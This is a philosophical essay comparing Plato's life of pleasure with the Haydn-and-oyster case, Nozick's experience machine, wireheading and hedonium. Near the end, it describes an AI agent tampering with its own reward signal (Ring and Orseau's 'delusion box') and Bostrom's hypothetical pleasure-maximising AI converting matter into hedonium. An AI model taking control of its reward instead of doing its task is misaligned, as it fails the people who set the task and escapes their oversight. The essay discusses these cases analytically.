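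Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a story in his 1997 book on Mill (the passage appears on BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*). You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, succeed, travel, enjoy himself and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you choose Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like. Hardly anyone seems to change their mind, though by McTaggart's calculation they should. Crisp later defended hedonism in print, so he evidently did not think the story refuted it.

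Kraut rejects McTaggart's conclusion and considers four explanations of where the calculation goes wrong. One is that the oyster's pleasures may not accumulate. Because it has no idea of itself as something that lasts, it has one good now and another later, but never more good over time. This would apply even more clearly to Plato's creature, which retains nothing from one moment to the next. Yet an hour of pain seems worse for a mouse than a minute, whether or not the mouse thinks of itself as lasting, and it's hard to see why pleasure should be different.

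Or perhaps the value of such pleasures adds up only to a point. After some days or years, more of the same pleasure would do the oyster no further good.

A gentler version lets each year add something, but less than the year before. If the first year is worth 1 unit, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, the total gets closer and closer to 2 and never reaches it:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

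No length of life would then bring the oyster near 90,000. But this holds only if the value of each extra year shrinks fast enough. If the years are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is only about 7.5 after a thousand years, but it eventually passes any number, including 90,000. Kraut's suggestion therefore needs a reason why the value would shrink that quickly. Human beings tire of things, but a creature that remembers nothing cannot get bored, and its thousandth year may feel as pleasant as its first.

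Bramble gives hedonists a reason to choose Haydn's life, with its more varied pleasures, over the oyster's. He holds that a pleasure exactly like one a person has already felt adds nothing in itself to how well that person's life goes. An oyster that feels the same mild pleasure for ever would then gain nothing after the first time. The same view about pain would be much less attractive, since a second day of exactly the same agony surely makes a life worse.

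Kraut's preferred explanation is that some goods belong to a higher order than others, so that enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers. Writing more C papers would never make the first student the better one. Kraut thinks no further explanation is necessary, because our experience of both kinds of good makes the judgement self-evident.

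The comparison with students is less helpful than it looks, because we usually judge students by the quality of their work rather than the amount, and McTaggart refuses to judge lives that way. Higher orders also create a problem when quality declines in small steps. Suppose a long series of lives starts with Haydn's and ends with the oyster's, and each life is very slightly duller than the one before but lasts a thousand times as long. Each step looks like an improvement, yet Kraut has to say that at some point no extra length can make up for a slight loss of quality.

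Derek Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* describes a similar problem about populations. If we judge outcomes by total well-being, the best one can be an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, perhaps because they are painless but drab, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. McTaggart gets the same result by making one drab life longer instead of adding more lives. It may therefore not be enough to deny that the oyster's moments add up *for the oyster*, because someone could still add them up as Parfit's principle adds up separate lives.

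A hedonist could apply the idea of higher orders to pleasures. Bramble reports a related suggestion by Feldman, that a pleasure's value may depend on how suitable its object is. Pleasure in a beautiful painting would then count for more than pleasure in a bodily tingle, and some pleasures might count for nothing. This would answer the objection about the oyster, but a critic will say that Feldman is now valuing beauty as well as pleasure.

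Most of these explanations work against McTaggart's oyster because it lives so long, and Protarchus would not. Suppose that each year of pleasure is worth 99.9 per cent of the year before. A mild pleasure worth 1 unit in the first year could never add up to more than 1,000 units, so the oyster's life would be worth less than Haydn's. But over 90 years the greatest pleasures would lose only about 4 per cent of their total value. Kraut's higher orders do not depend on length, so they could still count against Protarchus's life. But Kraut's confidence comes from knowing what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and nobody can remember having the greatest pleasures without any thought.

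## The experience machine, wireheading and hedonium compared

Three modern cases resemble the life that Socrates offers Protarchus. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give people any experiences they want while cutting them off from the real world. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, usually with an electrode. Hedonium is hypothetical matter organised to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

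| Case | What the subject keeps | What it loses | Who chooses | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of pleasure | The greatest pleasures | Memory, knowledge, belief and calculation | Protarchus, for himself | Whether pleasure is enough without intelligence |
| Experience machine | Rich experience, thought, belief and memory | Contact with the real world | The person who would enter | Whether anything matters besides experience |
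| Wireheading | Its mind and its surroundings | Interest in almost everything else | The animal or person with the lever | Whether getting what one craves is the same as being well off |
| Hedonium | Pleasure, if the design works | Nothing, since it never had anything else | Whoever builds it | Whether more pleasure always makes the world better |

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two. While she is inside, she thinks it is all really happening. In 1989, Nozick dropped the breaks and asked whether anyone would enter for the rest of their life. He said the question is whether this would be the best life there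 is, not whether it would be better than torture.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made. He then imagines other machines that supply what this one lacks, such as a transformation machine that turns us into whoever we would like to be. He thinks we would still want something more, perhaps to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

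The person in Nozick's experience machine can still think. She believes she is writing a novel, remembers the last chapter and plans the next one. Protarchus would lose all of that in the life Socrates describes, but he would not be deceived, because a creature without beliefs has no false ones. Someone who objects to the machine only because of the deception therefore has no such objection to the jellyfish's life, while someone who cares only about having rich experiences can refuse the jellyfish's life and still enter the machine.

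Kraut comes close to this second position. He thinks well-being consists entirely of good experience, and that pleasure is only one part of good experience. He says a music lover who hears Bach's violin sonatas in the machine is no worse off than one who has the same experience in a concert hall. Yet he thinks no amount of an oyster's mild pleasure could match a good human life. Refusing the jellyfish's life counts against hedonism but not against Kraut's view, whereas refusing the machine counts against both if people refuse it because they value reality.

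Kraut also imagines a three-year-old who enters the machine for an uninterrupted experience of eating chocolate cake. She comes out at five and, having never known anything better, chooses two more years of cake, then two more. Kraut thinks her life is poor because it is so narrow, not because the cake is an illusion. A child who ate real cake all day without getting sick would be missing just as much. This seems right, but Kraut does not stipulate that cake gives her as much pleasure as a varied life would, so a hedonist can say that she is missing other pleasures. Her case also differs from Protarchus's because she can still remember the cake and ask for more.

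The less the machine's user can think, the closer she comes to Plato's case, and Kraut finds Nozick unclear about how much she can think. If the machine gives her only a dreamlike sense of reading a great book, without any of the words, she is much nearer to the jellyfish. But if she takes in every word, she could learn physics in the tank, and so would not be entirely cut off from reality. Nozick says that she would "think and feel" that she was writing a novel, which suggests that she can think a fair amount.

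There is no good evidence that Nozick had the *Philebus* in mind. He names no predecessor in his 1974 passage. In 1989 he discusses a life of "mindless pleasures", which is closer to Plato's case, but he keeps it separate from the machine and quotes Mill on the satisfied pig. Buscicchi, in *Robert Nozick's Metaverse Machine*, thinks the machine probably comes from Ray Bradbury's 1957 story "The Happiness Machine". Explicit comparisons between Plato's case and Nozick's are hard to find. Kraut discusses Plato and Aristotle alongside the machine but never cites the *Philebus*, and O'Reilly calls the passage at *Philebus* 21 a thought experiment but never mentions Nozick.

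### What people choose

Most people refuse Nozick's machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented the 1974 version to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the case, such as a worry that the machine might not work.

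In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent wanted to leave when told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when told they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, more of them should have chosen Monaco.

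De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with students who were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about one in ten swapped, though swapping was free. The bias probably affects answers about the machine, but De Brigard's experiment cannot show how much. Each group had only 24 students, and making the machine the status quo did not remove the bias.

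Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55 per cent of the students said that Boris should spend the rest of his life in the machine. Weijers concludes that this fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

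Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that someone could value reality and still think that Boris should give it up for so much extra pleasure. Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. But Boris now gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even someone nearly certain of hedonism should choose it in that case, in case it matters. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some chance of mattering, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

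### Protarchus's attachment to his own life

Status quo bias could explain much of what Protarchus says. He can think and he enjoys himself, so the mixed life is roughly the one he already has. Someone who only wanted to keep his present life would reject both the life of pleasure and the life of intelligence and prefer the mixture, as Protarchus does. He is sure that everyone would agree with him, but everyone he knows has a mixed life too.

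The bias does not explain why Protarchus changed his mind. He accepted the life of pleasure at once and gave way only when Socrates told him what he would lose. Perhaps he had been picturing his own life with more pleasure in it. In that case Socrates corrected his mistake about the offer, and the bias may have begun to affect him once he saw how different the new life would be.

His attachment might also be reasonable. Basil Smith, a critic of De Brigard's experiments, thinks that people who want to keep their own friends and surroundings are holding on to things of value. Later results in Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) fit this view. There, 42 per cent of people thought it would be best for them to enter a machine, but 68 per cent did when told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. If Protarchus refused because he would lose people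 he loves, he was not being irrational, but his refusal would be poor evidence about how good the life is for a creature that never had anyone to lose.

De Brigard tested for the bias by reversing the choice. Nobody can do this with Plato's case, because a jellyfish cannot consider an offer to become human. An experimenter could instead ask which life would be better for a child who has not been born yet. If the two lives were equally pleasant, though, the question would have the same problem as Rowland's survey. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose the life with intelligence, because intelligence would not reduce the child's pleasure and has a 5 per cent chance of being worth something in itself. To learn how much people value intelligence, the experimenter would have to ask how much pleasure they would trade for it.

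No published survey seems to have put Plato's case to people. The closest is Inglis's (2021) survey in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*. Inglis argues that Nozick's machine is a bad test of hedonism because it offers much more than pleasure, including chances to pursue truth and beauty. She asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want. They rejected it much more clearly than people reject Nozick's machine, but Inglis asked about the future of the whole world, whereas Socrates asks Protarchus about his own life. Her participants may also have been thinking of drug addiction, or imagining that they would get bored.

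### Wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their brains. Olds later called these parts "pleasure centers". In a 1965 experiment, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague let rats press for either food or stimulation, and some chose stimulation so consistently that they starved. The word "wirehead" comes from the science fiction of Larry Niven, who imagined people addicted to a current in the brain.

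These rats were not necessarily in bliss. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *wanting* something from *liking* it, and an animal can do one without the other. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a food without relying on how hard it works to get it. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat more by stimulating their brains. The rats did not react as though the food tasted any better, and if anything they seemed to like it less.

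Human cases are hard to interpret too. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a patient known as B-19 a button that stimulated his brain. B-19 pressed it more than a thousand times in one session and protested when Heath's team took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have since questioned whether the electrode gave him much pleasure, since it may mainly have made him want to press the button again.

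If the stimulation produces craving more than pleasure, wireheading can be almost the reverse of Plato's case. Protarchus would have the greatest pleasures but could not plan for more. A rat at the lever has learned how to get more stimulation and works hard for it, but may not enjoy it much. A hedonist has no reason to recommend a life of craving without pleasure. The rats are also a problem for Eudoxus's appeal to what all creatures aim at, since an animal can pursue something single-mindedly without enjoying it. If the stimulation is intensely pleasant, however, the hedonist must say that it is good for the rat, at least until the rat starves.

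People also use "wireheading" for an artificial agent that takes control of its own reward signal, which may involve no pleasure at all. Engineers can train an agent with a number, called its reward, that goes up when it does its task well. If the agent can change the number directly, it no longer needs to do the task to raise it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that lets an idealised agent rewrite its own inputs. An agent built to maximise reward has a reason to use the box, but one built to gain knowledge does not, because it can learn nothing about the world from it.

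The delusion box resembles Nozick's machine, but Ring and Orseau's argument holds whether or not the agent feels anything, so it has no bearing on whether pleasure is good. The agent also doesn't have to give up any intelligence, and it may need memory and planning to keep control of its reward. The reward no longer depends on the task, which is a problem mainly for the people who wanted the task done.

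### Hedonium

It is unclear who coined the word "hedonium". Carl Shulman used it in a 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which compares it with matter organised to produce as much pain as possible. Nick Bostrom describes it in more detail in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise pleasure. To save resources, the AI might leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, such as memory, sense perception, executive function (which covers planning) and language.

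This is very close to what Socrates removes from the life he offers Protarchus, though his purpose is to test pleasure, while the AI's is to produce more of it. Attachment to the status quo might explain why Protarchus would refuse to become a jellyfish, but it cannot make a newly built unit of hedonium worse off, because the unit has had no earlier life.

Few people recommend making hedonium, but the recommendation follows easily from the view that only pleasure is good and that more of it makes a world better. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, has said that this view commits classical utilitarians to converting all the matter they can reach into hedonium. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium and we keep the Milky Way. If there are a hundred billion other galaxies, keeping ours would reduce the possible pleasure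 by about one part in a hundred billion.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. These minds could be more complex than hedonium. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue more generally in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a future could seem wonderful to the people in it and still miss most of its potential value. If hedonism is true, a rich and free civilisation that never builds hedonium could be an example.

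Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that happiness is not all we value. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls a futurist who predicted that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery without the work. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He values the joy, but he also wants the discovery to be real. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he adds that a mind with every human value except boredom might spend the rest of time replaying one ideal experience.

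These are good reasons for people like Yudkowsky not to turn themselves into hedonium. They are weaker reasons for thinking that hedonium has no value, because a hedonist can grant that we want discoveries and variety but deny that these are good in themselves. The objection about boredom also depends on whether the hedonium is one mind or many. Bramble, who thinks that an exactly repeated pleasure adds nothing to a person's life, could object to one mind enjoying the same moment for a billion years, but it is less clear that he could object to a billion minds each enjoying it once.

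Whether hedonium would need memory depends partly on the kind of pleasure. A feeling of warmth might last only a moment, but Kraut points out that when we listen to music, we hear each moment in light of what came before and what we expect next. A mind that kept nothing from one note to the next could not enjoy a melody. Someone building hedonium could leave out memory by producing only simple bodily pleasures, if those can be as great as the pleasures of music.

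Awareness is harder to leave out of hedonium, because matter that feels nothing has no value to a hedonist, even if it closely resembles a brain's reward system. If Gosling is right about the jellyfish, a unit of hedonium could still feel pleasure without believing that it does, but the simplest design might produce no enjoyment at all if O'Reilly is right.

A builder who was unsure whether stripped-down minds can feel pleasure would have a reason to leave some intelligence in. Suppose that ten stripped-down minds take the same resources to build as one fuller mind, that the fuller mind will certainly feel 1 unit of pleasure, and that the stripped-down minds will each feel 1 unit if they can feel anything. If the chance that they can is 5 per cent, the expected pleasure from all ten is only half a unit, so the fuller mind is the better choice. Above 10 per cent, the ten stripped-down minds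 have the higher expected total, even when it is still very likely that none of them would feel anything.
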